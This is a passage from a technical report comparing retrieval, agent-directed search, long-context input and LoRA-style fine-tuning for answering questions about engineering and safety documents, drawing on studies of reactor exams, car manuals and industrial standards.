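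A stricter test is to remove a procedure from the index and then ask about it, so that the search returns only similar procedures. Rossi and colleagues did this with the ship manuals. Even when the question used the right terms or named the right manual, 52% to 68% of the answers were wrong. Rossi and colleagues saw promise in the rest, some of which adapted a similar procedure correctly. On a ship with an undocumented fault, a suggestion may be better than nothing, but the operator must know that it is only a suggestion. Rossi and colleagues conclude that the system should always show its sources.

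Refusing valid questions is also a problem, because engineers are likely to abandon a tool that often does this. In the first release of the railway system, users sometimes got the standard refusal message when they asked a valid question.

### Results on railway standards and an aircraft manual

Russo and colleagues built the railway retrieval system for NIER Engineering, whose engineers consult three long European signalling specifications, one of which has 701 pages. Confidentiality agreements ruled out online services, so the system runs on the company's own machines with a small open-weight model. It shows the retrieved chunks beside each answer.

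Five users rated the answers from 1 to 4 in three rounds:

| Release | Main changes | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Embedding search only | 44% | 23% |
| Second | BM25 added, prompt revised | 30% | 39% |
| Third | Tables stored separately with short summaries, newer model | 15% | 62% |

The reported average rating for the first release is 1.25, but the percentages reported for that release give about 2.2. The second and third releases averaged 2.69 and 3.21. The improvement is large, but each release changed several things at once, so it's unclear from the ratings how much came from better search. Even in the third release, about one answer in seven received the lowest rating. The remaining failures mostly involved very long tables and answers that depended on several sections far apart from each other.

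The Cessna study shows how a small search error can become a safety error. Its system searches images of the manual's pages and passes the top five to a model. For a question about how to remove a radio antenna, the search returned the page with the diagram but missed the page before it, which had the procedure. The model wrote plausible steps from the diagram but left out the manual's first step, turning off the master switch.

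This was one of 400 test questions, which a model wrote and aviation experts checked. Ha and colleagues didn't test the system with technicians at work. Adding the pages before and after each result would have supplied the missing procedure but made the input longer.

### Letting the model direct the search

A fixed pipeline searches the same way whatever it finds, so the model can't try again if the first search fails. In agent-directed search, the model can run a search, read the results and decide what to search for next.

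In a July 2026 paper, de Costa and colleagues describe how Ontario Power Generation moved to this approach in stages. The company used the system for its rate cases, the filings in which it justifies its prices to the regulator, and the system had no role in reactor safety at its nuclear plants.

The original system combined keyword and embedding search, re-ranked the results and gave the model 15,000 to 25,000 tokens of text. The same question always produced the same passages, which made errors easy to trace. But the system couldn't recover when the question's wording didn't match the documents or the answer was spread across several of them.

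In the next version, the model could call the search itself. It knew how the filings were organised and could limit a search to one exhibit or year. Each search returned about five chunks, and the model could then rephrase the query. If the chunks pointed strongly to one document, a subordinate agent could read it in full and return a summary. The rule for doing so is

Δ*U* > λ₁Δ*T* + λ₂Δ*C*

where Δ*U* is the expected gain in evidence, Δ*T* the extra time and Δ*C* the extra cost, and the two λs set how much time and cost matter. The rule is tidy, but nobody can know how useful a document will be before reading it, so Δ*U* has to be an estimate.

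The latest version plans before it searches. The main agent divides the question into parts and assigns some to subagents. Each subagent returns only its findings, which keeps the main agent's context window from filling up with search results. The agents can also write short programs to run searches and process the results.

The logs record 67 chunk searches and seven full-document reads, so the system usually worked from chunks rather than whole documents. The median task took 92.1 seconds, and the longest took 223. De Costa and colleagues say that complex research typically takes 10 to 20 minutes, so the logs don't seem to include such work. The researchers count all six logged rate-case runs as successful but give no accuracy score.

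They also didn't run the three versions on the same questions, so the paper doesn't establish that the latest one gives better answers. They conclude that improving retrieval is better than fine-tuning for large, changing collections of regulatory documents, but they didn't test a fine-tuned model.

In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025), Balu, Geissler and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS compared agent-based and ordinary retrieval on the same 58 questions about Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. Each question named a component and a weakness, such as a camera that performs poorly in rain, and asked for a safety requirement. The documents searched included Apollo's documentation and car safety standards.

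In the agent-based version, each document had its own agent, which could search for facts or use a summary. A top-level agent chose the three most relevant documents, and their agents prepared short texts for the final answer. An LLM judge rated these texts as much more relevant than the chunks from ordinary retrieval. But using agents, ordinary retrieval or no retrieval made little difference to how similar the final answers were to the experts' requirements.

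The relevance result is weaker than it looks. In the published example, the agents' texts were already complete draft requirements, and one was identical to the final answer. A judge would naturally rate such a text as more relevant to the question than a raw extract from a standard. GPT-3.5, an old model, was also both the writer and the judge.

The similarity score may have missed improvements. In the rain example, the agent-based answer mentioned radar and lidar as alternatives to the camera, while the answer without retrieval only mentioned that detection must not become inaccurate or late. Balu and colleagues suspect that human experts would prefer the more specific answers, but they didn't ask any experts.

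Agent-directed search makes the most sense for questions that need evidence from several places, such as the railway questions that still failed. A fixed search is faster and easier to audit when looking up a single clause or torque value. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes an assistant that gives staff at one scientific facility this choice through a "Fast" and a "Thinking" mode.

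### Putting whole manuals in the context window

Some models can now take in several manuals at once, so it is possible to skip the search. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with search on 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a collaborative robot. Two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered each question.

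With all three manuals in the input, 73.1% of the answers were correct, compared with 65.4% for embedding search. In 52 of the 324 pairs of answers, only the whole-manual answer was correct, and in 27 only the retrieval answer was. The difference is statistically significant. Response times were similar, but including the whole manuals used about 248,000 tokens per question instead of 8,400 and cost 26 times as much.

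Both scores are too low for unsupervised safety advice, though they probably understate the quality of the answers. The LLM judge marked some answers wrong for saying that the manuals didn't contain the information, even when this was true. The experiment also tested keyword and embedding search only separately, so combining them might have closed part of the gap.

Other research is less consistent. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that earlier work found long inputs generally give more accurate answers but are much more expensive. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes recent comparisons as contradictory, and cites evidence that models make good use of far less text than their advertised context windows hold. In *LongR* (2026), adding simple retrieval to a small model raised its score on a test of reasoning over long documents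 only slightly, from 32.99 to 34.59. One explanation the paper offers is that passages similar to the question can lack the context that connects them.

Giving the model whole manuals helps when a rule's exception appears far from the rule, because the exception is always in the input. But the model may still overlook it, and the text must be just as clean and current as for retrieval. The plant's 3,000 pages also wouldn't fit in the context window of GPT-5.5, which holds about 1.05 million tokens. At 600 tokens a page, they would take 1.8 million.

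A firm can also combine the approaches by using search to find the right manual or chapter and then giving the model all of it. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using ordinary retrieval by default and longer inputs when the search seems unreliable or the question needs several sections. But an unreliable search can be hard to recognise, as the high score for the wrong seal showed. It may be safer to choose the method by type of question, for example by always loading the full chapter when someone asks how to isolate equipment before working on it.

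## Fine-tuning with few labelled examples

If a model has the right passage and still misjudges the case, better retrieval won't help, but fine-tuning may, because it trains the model on the judgements of the firm's own experts. The car supplier in the earlier example has 80 approved hazard analyses to train on. It needs to know how training uses each one and how much a model can learn from so few.

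### What a training step does

The training program gives the model an input, such as a hazardous situation, together with the answer an expert approved. It then goes through the answer token by token. At each position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss for the whole answer is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

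where x is the input and yₜ is the answer's token at position t. Suppose the approved controllability rating is C3 and the model gives the token "3" a probability of 0.2. That token adds 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.51.

The program works out how a small change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It usually processes a small batch of examples at a time. Hwang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model for the US reactor operator exam, used batches of eight. They left the question tokens out of the loss, so the model learned to write the answers rather than the questions.

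This loss gives every token of the answer the same weight. If an approved answer has a one-token rating and 150 tokens of reasons, the rating makes up less than 1% of the tokens in the loss. The model can therefore lower its loss a lot by learning the firm's style while still choosing the wrong rating. The team should track the number of correct ratings as well as the loss.

An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. With 80 examples in batches of eight, an epoch takes ten updates. Hwang and colleagues ran three epochs, and Jeon and colleagues ran four for the agent that chooses a structural calculation. Each further epoch can help the model learn the task, but can also lead it to memorise the examples.

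A model overfits when it memorises its training examples at the expense of its performance on new cases. The sign of overfitting is that the training loss keeps falling while the loss on separate validation cases levels off or rises. If the validation loss falls to 0.90 after the third epoch and climbs to 1.10 by the fifth, the team should keep the weights saved after the third.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A*, followed this procedure with 270 worked answers from a university course and 36 validation answers. Validation loss fell through all five epochs, mostly in the first three, so there was no sign of overfitting. The best version finished with a validation loss of 0.733 per token, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 48%.

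The model mainly learned the form of the answers. The share of its answers with the heading "Solution" rose from 9% to 100%, and their wording moved closer to the reference answers, but nobody tested whether the derivations were correct. The instructions, as Lu and colleagues describe them, didn't specify that heading, so adding a line to the prompt might have worked as well as fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they didn't compare fine-tuning with a stronger prompt.

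### Raw text, approved answers and rewards

Continued pre-training applies the same loss to every token of raw documents. It needs no labels, so a firm with many manuals but few approved answers can use it. The model learns vocabulary and phrasing from the documents but doesn't practise answering questions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that simple continued pre-training on a small collection is ineffective, and proposes first having a model write a larger body of text from the documents.

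Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and approved answers, as in the steps above. It suits ratings, classifications and fixed formats, where the firm can show what a good answer looks like with an example.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, needs no worked answers, but it does need a program that can score the model's attempts correctly. A program can score a calculation with a known solution or code that has to pass a test, but it cannot establish whether a driver could have kept control of a car. If it checked only the layout of a hazard table, it would reward a well-formatted table even when the contents made no sense.

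*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tasks that have expert answers but no automatic score. One copy of the model is given the question and the expert's answer, while another is given only the question and writes a response. Training moves the second copy's probabilities towards those of the first. On a test of choosing software tools, a model solved 42% of the tasks unaided and all of them when given a matching expert answer, so the first copy was good enough to train the second. The paper reports better accuracy on new tasks than supervised fine-tuning, and much less forgetting of old ones. The tests covered chemistry, medicine and tool use, so the method's value for engineering judgement remains uncertain.

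A firm could also train its own model from scratch. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* describes how researchers at Ontario Power Generation tried this in 2025, using one open textbook about Canada's CANDU reactors. The model could take in only 256 tokens at a time, or about 190 words. After 20 epochs it produced suitable terms, such as "decay reactions" and the name of the Darlington nuclear plant, but its text often became incoherent after a few tokens.

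The model's published dimensions imply more than 100 million weights, and a single textbook contains far too little text to train them well. The researchers suggest further training a small existing model instead, which would already have learned English. Doing that on the company's own machines would keep the data just as private.

### LoRA and QLoRA

A model's weights are arranged in large matrices, and full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

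W′ = W + BA

Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number of trained values falls from

4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216

to

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072

or 0.78% of the original. Each row of A detects one pattern in what enters the matrix, and the matching column of B sets how the output changes when that pattern is present. Rank 16 therefore allows 16 such adjustments to each matrix. In practice most programs also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor, which was 2 in the reactor exam study.

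LoRA mainly saves memory during training. The training program stores running averages for each number it adjusts, and *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that LoRA needs these averages only for the small matrices. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method reduced memory use threefold for GPT-3 and matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the four models compared. After training, a team can add BA to W, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. The team can also keep the small matrices in a separate file and use one base model for several tasks.

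QLoRA also saves memory on the frozen weights by storing them in 4 bits. A model with 31 billion weights, the size that Hwang and colleagues trained with ordinary LoRA, takes 62 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 16 GB at 4. The rounding can reduce accuracy somewhat, so it makes sense to test the 4-bit model before training it.

A higher rank lets the model fit the examples more closely, with diminishing returns. In the course study, the larger model's gain in similarity to the reference answers was 0.041 at rank 4, 0.073 at rank 8 and 0.087 at rank 16. With only 80 cases, rank 8 seems a reasonable place to start.

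Neither method reduces the work of obtaining good examples. The supplier's 200 hazard analyses take 400 expert hours to write, whether the program then trains 131,072 or 16.8 million numbers per matrix.

### Models that customers can still fine-tune

LoRA requires access to a model's weights. A firm has that access with an open-weight model, such as the Gemma 4 model used for the reactor exam, and can train it whenever it likes. For closed models, OpenAI's remaining self-serve fine-tuning and Microsoft's extension for two 2024 models are available only to existing customers, so a new customer cannot use either to train a current leading model.

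Hosted fine-tuning also gives the customer less control. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the services of OpenAI and Google. At the time, OpenAI let customers set only the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and didn't disclose whether it used LoRA. Before preparing examples for a hosted service, a firm should find out which model version it can train, when the provider will retire it and whether the firm can take the trained matrices elsewhere.

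### Getting more out of scarce examples

Setting the test cases aside first matters even more when a model writes new training material, because a reworded test case could otherwise end up in the training set.

A firm can generate extra questions and answers from its own procedures, and from standards if its licence allows it. Shenfeld and colleagues started with about 200,000 tokens of encyclopedia articles on natural disasters and generated questions and answers totalling roughly five times that length. Such pairs need heavy filtering. For one of their datasets, Wu, Wu and Zou had GPT-4o write a question and answer from each of about 2,000 news articles. GPT-4o then checked that each question made sense without the article, and they dropped any question it could already answer, which left 277 pairs.

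Many archives contain approved answers without the reasoning behind them. Hwang and colleagues had official answers to 3,577 exam questions but no explanations, so they used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write them. They gave it each question with the correct option and related handbook passages, and it explained step by step why that option was right. They then trained the smaller model on these explanations, a method called distillation.

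The supplier could treat old hazard ratings in the same way, but a model asked to justify a rating will usually find a way to do so, even when the rating is wrong. It seems wise to have the stronger model rate each case first without seeing the approved rating. An engineer can then examine the cases where the two ratings differ.

For some tasks, software can produce the labels. Jeon and colleagues needed examples of which type of calculation suits which structural problem. They made up 150 problems, solved each with every available method and applied a fixed rule to the results. For instance, they labelled a problem "first-order approximation" if that method came within 5% of a full simulation and failure wasn't extremely rare. An engineer who prefers a 3% limit can regenerate all the labels automatically.

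The fine-tuned model chose the right type for 13 of 20 new problems, compared with 8 before training. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance. The approach also can't be applied to most of a HARA, because there is no formula for the three ratings used to look up the ASIL in a table.

Training on twenty reworded versions of one ASIL D case may teach the model to cope with different phrasing, but the versions still contain only one expert judgement. The supplier's eight severe training cases therefore provide only eight expert judgements, however many versions a model writes.

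A qualified person also has to review the examples the model generates. Lu and colleagues spot-checked about 20% of their 360 course examples and corrected the problems they found. As with extracted pages, sampling isn't enough for the critical items, so an engineer should read every generated example that involves a severe hazard.

The last step before training is to remove copies of test items. Hwang and colleagues compared questions ignoring punctuation, spaces and capitalization, and deleted the 711 of 4,289 practice questions that matched an exam question. This missed reworded questions, which matter because the NRC writes some exam questions by modifying old ones. Of 124 exam questions with no exact match, 93 were at least 75% similar to a training question, measured by shared three-character sequences. Leaving those 93 out of the test barely changed the overall score.

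Software should flag near-matches for an engineer instead of deleting them, because two hazard cases with almost the same wording may deserve different ratings.

### How the generating model's errors carry over

A model trained on another model's text also learns its mistakes. In *Stick to What You Know*, researchers fine-tuned a small model on 3,468 general requests and checked the factual claims in its later answers against web searches. With the original human-written training answers, evidence supported 76.6% of the claims. This fell to 73.0% when they replaced the answers to factual questions with text the model had written before fine-tuning. It rose to 80.1% when they first checked that text against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims. Checking generated examples against a source therefore seems worthwhile.

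Wrong reasoning is harder to catch than wrong facts. An answer with the right letter gets full marks on the reactor exam, even if the explanation behind it is faulty. Hwang and colleagues used a single model to write all their explanations, and they warn that its biases may have passed to the trained model unnoticed. A second model from another developer could check these explanations for weak steps, but an engineer should still read the reasoning in severe cases.

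Hwang and colleagues also trained a version on questions accompanied by handbook passages, to teach it to use retrieved text. It scored about two points lower than the version trained without passages. Gemini had written the explanations in the training examples from passages found by one search method, but the examples included passages found by another, so the explanations could rely on facts missing from the passages beside them. The researchers suspect this mismatch caused the lower score, although they didn't test that separately. If they are right, the model learned to make confident statements that its sources don't support, which is a serious fault in a system meant to cite them. The simple remedy is to use the same passages for writing an explanation and for training on it.

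Topics missing from the training examples can also do harm. On one of the 14 exam papers, the model scored 3.7 points below its average for that type of reactor before fine-tuning and 10.7 points below its new average afterwards. The paper wasn't unusually hard for the original model, so the researchers think the training questions covered its topics poorly. The overall average doesn't show this weakness. The supplier should list the road situations and malfunctions in its 80 cases and expect weaker results on any that are absent.

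### Why training is a poor way to add isolated facts

Suppose a plant changes a valve's test interval from twelve months to six and fine-tunes its model on one question and answer stating the new interval. The training makes "six months" a more probable answer to that question. The model may still answer "twelve months" to other questions about the valve, because it learned the old interval in earlier training.

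FineTuneBench showed this with the models that customers could fine-tune in late 2024. GPT-4o learned to answer all of its training questions about recent news, but got only 56% right when the researchers reworded them. The smaller GPT-4o mini got 98% of the reworded questions right. But both models nearly always failed when the researchers moved the date in a question into the future. One model had learned that it was 103 °F at a baseball game in September 2024, and it gave the same temperature for a game in 2030.

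Changed rules were even harder for models to learn. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a new US guideline that raised the age for routine RSV vaccination of healthy adults from 60 to 75. When asked for the age, the model correctly said 75, but it still recommended the vaccine for a healthy woman of 72 because she was over 60. On average, OpenAI's models were right in 40% of cases like hers. Engineers also usually ask about particular cases, such as a specific pump or valve, so a model could pass a test on the new rule and still apply the old one in practice.

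*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that fit their existing knowledge. As they learn the unfamiliar facts, their tendency to give false answers rises in proportion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence of one way this happens, in which newly learned answers become more probable even where they are irrelevant.

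Since then, researchers have shown that training can add facts reliably if there is enough varied text about them. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model devise ways to study each document, such as building a timeline or linking a fact to related ones, and write training text accordingly. They compared this with simpler methods on 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia:

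| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The documents themselves, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Varied study material | 66.3% |

The same model scored 65.9% without the extra training when the right document was in its prompt. To match that score by training, Lin and colleagues generated about four billion words of text, or more than a million for each test question. Accuracy also fell when they added more documents, until they raised the learning rate and mixed in much more general text. A plant would have to repeat at least part of this work whenever a procedure changed, so the method makes more sense for stable background knowledge than for details that may change, such as test intervals.

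Penalising a model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself protects what it already knows much better than LoRA does. When Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, the model forgot about as many old facts as it did with ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty also worked on 15,000 realistic training examples, where accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 points for ordinary fine-tuning. Further training can also harm reasoning and reading comprehension, according to studies listed in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

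A team that wants to teach a model a skill or a format may not want it to learn new facts. Kaplan and colleagues largely prevented this by training only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. In their main experiment, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it still answered 93% of the old questions correctly, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. A team can restrict LoRA to the same layers, as Lu and colleagues did, but it would need to check that LoRA gives the same protection, because Kaplan and colleagues trained those layers in full.

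*Stick to What You Know* proposes removing unfamiliar facts from the training answers instead. For each claim in an answer, software asks the model five questions before fine-tuning and samples two replies to each. If the replies don't consistently support the claim, another model rewrites the answer without it. After training on the rewritten answers, evidence supported 56% of the model's claims in short biographies, up from 36%. The model had mostly become more cautious, declining to write about 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 before. The total number of supported claims fell by about half.

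A model that has learned to decline won't give an engineer the test interval they need. But the method removes only facts that the model would have to supply from memory, so facts stated in the input can stay. If an approved answer depends on a clause, the firm can include that clause with the question in the training input. The model then learns to apply a rule it is given, and when the rule changes, the firm replaces the clause in the input instead of retraining the model.

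## The three methods tested on the same engineering questions

Several studies have tested unadapted, retrieval-based and fine-tuned models on the same engineering questions, and the best method varied between studies. Fine-tuning improved scores more than retrieval did on US reactor operator exams. Retrieval did best on questions about industrial 3D printing and on BMW's car manuals and defect tickets. On Japanese river standards, a small fine-tuned model outscored a larger one that used a knowledge graph. Much of the variation comes from differences in the resources available to each method.

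### Reactor operator exams

Until 2021, the NRC tested future reactor operators on general subjects such as reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components. The pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. Hwang and colleagues gave an open model with 31 billion parameters all 14 exams held in March from 2015 to 2021, seven for pressurised-water reactors and seven for boiling-water reactors. The exams had 697 usable questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%.

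The researchers fine-tuned the model on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations. For retrieval, a keyword search supplied up to four passages from US Department of Energy handbooks. They also trained versions of the model on questions paired with passages.

| Set-up | Correct answers | Papers passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 51.9% | 0 |
| Retrieval, fixed-size chunks | 62.3% | 0 |
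| Retrieval, structure-aware chunks | 64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, plus retrieval from fixed-size chunks | 79.8% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, plus retrieval from structure-aware chunks | 77.6% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, fixed-size chunks | 77.5% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, structure-aware chunks | 75.5% | 4 |

Fine-tuning alone added about 24 points, nearly twice as much as the better form of retrieval. But the best set-up still got one question in five wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 76.6% to 82.6%, so it isn't clear that it meets the 80% standard. The exams also don't cover plant-specific systems, technical specifications or emergency procedures.

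Counting passed papers exaggerates the differences. With 50 questions per paper, a candidate who answers 80% correctly on average passes each paper about 58% of the time, or about eight times in 14. A candidate who averages 75.6% passes about four times in 14. Doubling the passes from four to eight therefore takes a gain of only about four percentage points in accuracy. To pass 19 papers out of 20, a model would have to answer about 87% of questions correctly.

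The experiment also tested only a weak form of prompting. The unadapted model received each question without worked examples, while the fine-tuned model had trained on thousands of step-by-step explanations. Some of the gain may come from learning to work through a question methodically, and the unadapted model might have learned this too from a few of the same explanations in its prompt.

The fine-tuned model may also have benefited from practice questions that resembled exam questions, because Hwang and colleagues removed only exact copies from the training set. When they excluded the 93 exam questions most likely to have a near-copy, the best set-up passed nine papers instead of eight. But they checked for near-copies of only the 124 exam questions with no exact match in the question banks. For the other 573, they removed the identical practice question but didn't check for reworded versions.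 If the banks contain many of these, part of the fine-tuned model's advantage comes from practice on near-copies of the test.

Fine-tuning didn't help on questions with figures, such as piping diagrams and graphs:

| Set-up | 561 text-only questions | 136 questions with figures |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 47.2% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.1% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuned, plus retrieval from fixed-size chunks | 82.5% | 68.4% |

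All five fine-tuned set-ups scored lower on these questions than the unadapted model. Training had changed only the part of the model that handles language, and the search supplied text without the handbooks' diagrams. With 136 questions, a drop of six points could be chance. But the overall average rose so much that nobody would have noticed a drop without scoring these questions separately. A plant that fine-tunes a model should also score questions that depend on drawings separately, and may find that the unadapted model is the better choice for them.

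The fine-tuned model did unusually badly on the March 2015 paper, probably because the practice questions had covered its topics poorly. Searching the handbooks didn't fill the gap, since the best set-up scored 68% on this paper, 11 points below its boiling-water average. The March 2020 pressurised-water paper, by contrast, was probably just hard, since the unadapted model scored 4.2 points below its average and the best set-up 6.2 points below.

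A team can compare the two drops without further testing, because it will already have both sets of scores. The comparison can only suggest where to look, because the margin of error on a single paper is about 11 points either way, and with 14 papers one could easily stand out by chance. The team should then check whether the training examples lack those topics.

Fine-tuning may change which chunking method works best, but the evidence is uncertain. Structure-aware chunks were better by 16 questions out of 697 before fine-tuning, and fixed-size chunks were better by 15 afterwards. Hwang and colleagues suggest that an unadapted model needs a complete explanation, while a trained one needs only the deciding fact, which the overlapping fixed-size chunks are more likely to include. But the trained model may have done better with fixed-size chunks because it had less to read. Four of them contain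 at most 4,000 characters, whereas the structure-aware chunks could fill the full allowance of 7,000. The researchers also trained each version only once, and a second run might have shifted the scores by a few points. The reversal is a good reason to repeat the chunking test after fine-tuning, but it is only weak support for choosing fixed-size chunks in advance.

### Industrial 3D printing

Sagor and colleagues found the opposite order. RAG beat the unadapted model on accuracy for 75.5% of questions, while the fine-tuned model did so for only 5.6%. Four experts compared two answers at a time, so an answer could win without being correct. In a separate rating, the experts considered 72.4% of the RAG answers accurate and relevant. The study never compared RAG answers directly with fine-tuned ones.

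The fine-tuned model did so badly that something probably went wrong. The experts could understand only 31.8% of its answers and thought 8.5% suitable for real use, compared with 91.3% and 74.0% for RAG. A modest decline would be unsurprising after training on raw text. But the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was one millionth, 200 times lower than the rate Hwang and colleagues used. At that rate, training should hardly have changed the model, so its answers should have been about as good as before. Mostly unintelligible answers suggest a fault elsewhere, perhaps in the format of the prompts.

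The RAG result is more believable, since it fits the method's purpose and the experts strongly preferred its answers on every measure. The base model was Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024 that probably contained little information about specialised printing methods. A stronger model might improve less with the same documents.

### Car manuals and defect tickets at BMW

BMW's experiment gave fine-tuning a much better chance. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, used 2,168 sections of car manuals and 3,456 tickets describing vehicle defects. GPT-4o wrote as many questions and answers as each text would support. The researchers then divided these between training and testing:

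| Source | Training questions | Test questions | Training questions per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car manuals | 13,936 | 1,417 | 6.4 |
| Defect tickets | 10,704 | 2,294 | 3.1 |

The fine-tuned models had therefore been trained on other questions about the same manuals and tickets, but they still performed worse than RAG. On the tickets, both the unadapted and the fine-tuned models had low accuracy. RAG also did better under the paper's cost model.

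The tickets are full of part numbers, error codes and abbreviations. GPT-4o classed 16% of their words as unusual, compared with 1% in the manuals. Error codes follow no pattern that would let a model infer one from other tickets, so fine-tuning has to store each code separately in the model's weights, while retrieval only has to find the right ticket.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. On the manuals, fine-tuning did help the smallest model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama, whose performance became statistically indistinguishable from that of unadapted GPT-4o. Fine-tuning GPT-4o produced no detectable change, perhaps because it had already learned much of what the manuals contain. BMW's customers can read the manuals, and the researchers suspect that parts of them were in the models' original training data.

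The design favoured RAG because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single section or ticket, so one passage in the index always contained the whole answer. A real engineer might ask which suppliers' parts have failed in cold weather, and the answer could be spread over 40 tickets. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own. The models date from 2024, but RAG's advantage on the tickets seems likely to last because newer models would have no better access to BMW's private tickets.

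### Japanese river standards

Yasuno's test on Japan's standards for rivers and sediment control shows the clearest apparent win for a fine-tuned model over retrieval. It compared three systems on 100 questions about subjects such as levee design and dam maintenance. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3.

| System | Average score | Answers scoring 3 | Answers scoring 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
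| 20-billion-weight model, unadapted | 2.29 | 60% | 28% |
| The same model with a knowledge graph | 2.62 | 77% | 13% |
| 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuned | 2.92 | 92% | 0% |

The fine-tuned system started from a different model, which Yasuno didn't test before training, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 2.92 came from fine-tuning. The larger model also scored zero on three questions because it repeated the same short phrase hundreds of times, a technical problem unrelated to river engineering.

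Retrieval gave the model little of the standards' wording, because the graph contained little of it and the system passed on at most 2,000 characters. On planning questions, retrieval slightly lowered the score, from 2.75 to 2.62. Yasuno didn't test an ordinary search over the text of the standards, which is what most firms would build first. The fine-tuned model beat retrieval from only one rather sparse graph, so this is weak evidence about RAG in general.

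The scoring may also have favoured the fine-tuned model. To get full marks, an answer had to be accurate and specific, for example by correctly naming standards and chapters. The 715 training questions came from the graph, and about 70% of them were about where something appears in the standards, so fine-tuning trained the model on the kind of detail that the scoring rewarded. As the paper describes it, the judge received the question, the answer and the scoring guide, but no reference answer. A general model with 14 billion weights is unlikely to detect that an answer cites the wrong chapter for a Japanese dam rule, so the judge could have given full marks to a confident wrong reference.

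The questions that required exact values are especially relevant to safety work because they are the type for which an engineer most needs the original clause. On one about the sedimentation rate of a dam, one about average rainfall over a river basin and one about classifying landslide activity, the unadapted 20-billion-weight model scored 3 and the fine-tuned model scored 2. Yasuno attributes this difference to the larger model's better memory for numbers, but three questions are too few to prove much.

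### Tests of skill and form

The studies so far mostly tested knowledge. Jeon and colleagues tested a skill, choosing a type of structural calculation, and compared fine-tuning with a detailed prompt. The prompt gave the full selection rule, including when a quick approximation is unsafe. Without fine-tuning, the small model still chose the approximation too often. It was right on all eight problems where the approximation was the correct choice and wrong on the other 12. A larger model, also without fine-tuning, got ten of the 20 right.

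After training, the small model got 13 right. It recognised four of the six problems that needed ordinary simulation, but only two of the six that needed advanced methods, mostly because failure was very rare. When the untrained model chose the method, the estimated probability of failure was off by more than 300% on two problems. The improvement may be due to chance, and no version of the model was given similar solved problems in its prompt, which would have used the same 150 labels without training. Still, the result suggests that a written rule may not be enough when a model has to judge whether the rule's conditions apply.

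*Beyond Words* used 1,283 samples from an Italian company's IT security risk analyses. Fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at identifying threats and weaknesses from 48% to 83%, close to the human experts' 86%. RAG lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 48% to 47% and GPT-4's from 65% to 55%. The study is mainly of historical interest because its models are obsolete.

However, in 67% of scenarios, reviewers agreed that GPT-3.5 with RAG had found a real risk missing from the original analysis, compared with 9% for the unadapted model and zero for the fine-tuned one. A model trained to reproduce past analyses will tend to reproduce their omissions. The reviewers also rated none of the fine-tuned model's analyses as useful for taking action, but they rated none of the human experts' analyses as useful either, so this measure may mostly reflect how much explanation an answer contained.

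For form, *MCERF* (2026), a paper on questions about engineering documents, describes a simple test. The model had to return the text of a requested rule from a rulebook and nothing else. The score measured how closely the words matched, with 1 as the maximum:

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the paper's retrieval system | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on questions and answers from the rulebook | 0.86 |
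| GPT-4o with all the rules in its input | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 models | 0.93 |

The paper credits the improvement to better formatting, but the training pairs came from the same rulebook, so the model may also have memorised some of the rules. In either case, fine-tuning wasn't necessary, because putting the whole rulebook in the input worked slightly better, and so did using a newer model. The rulebook was evidently short enough to fit, which won't be true of a plant's whole document collection.

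### Using retrieval and fine-tuning together

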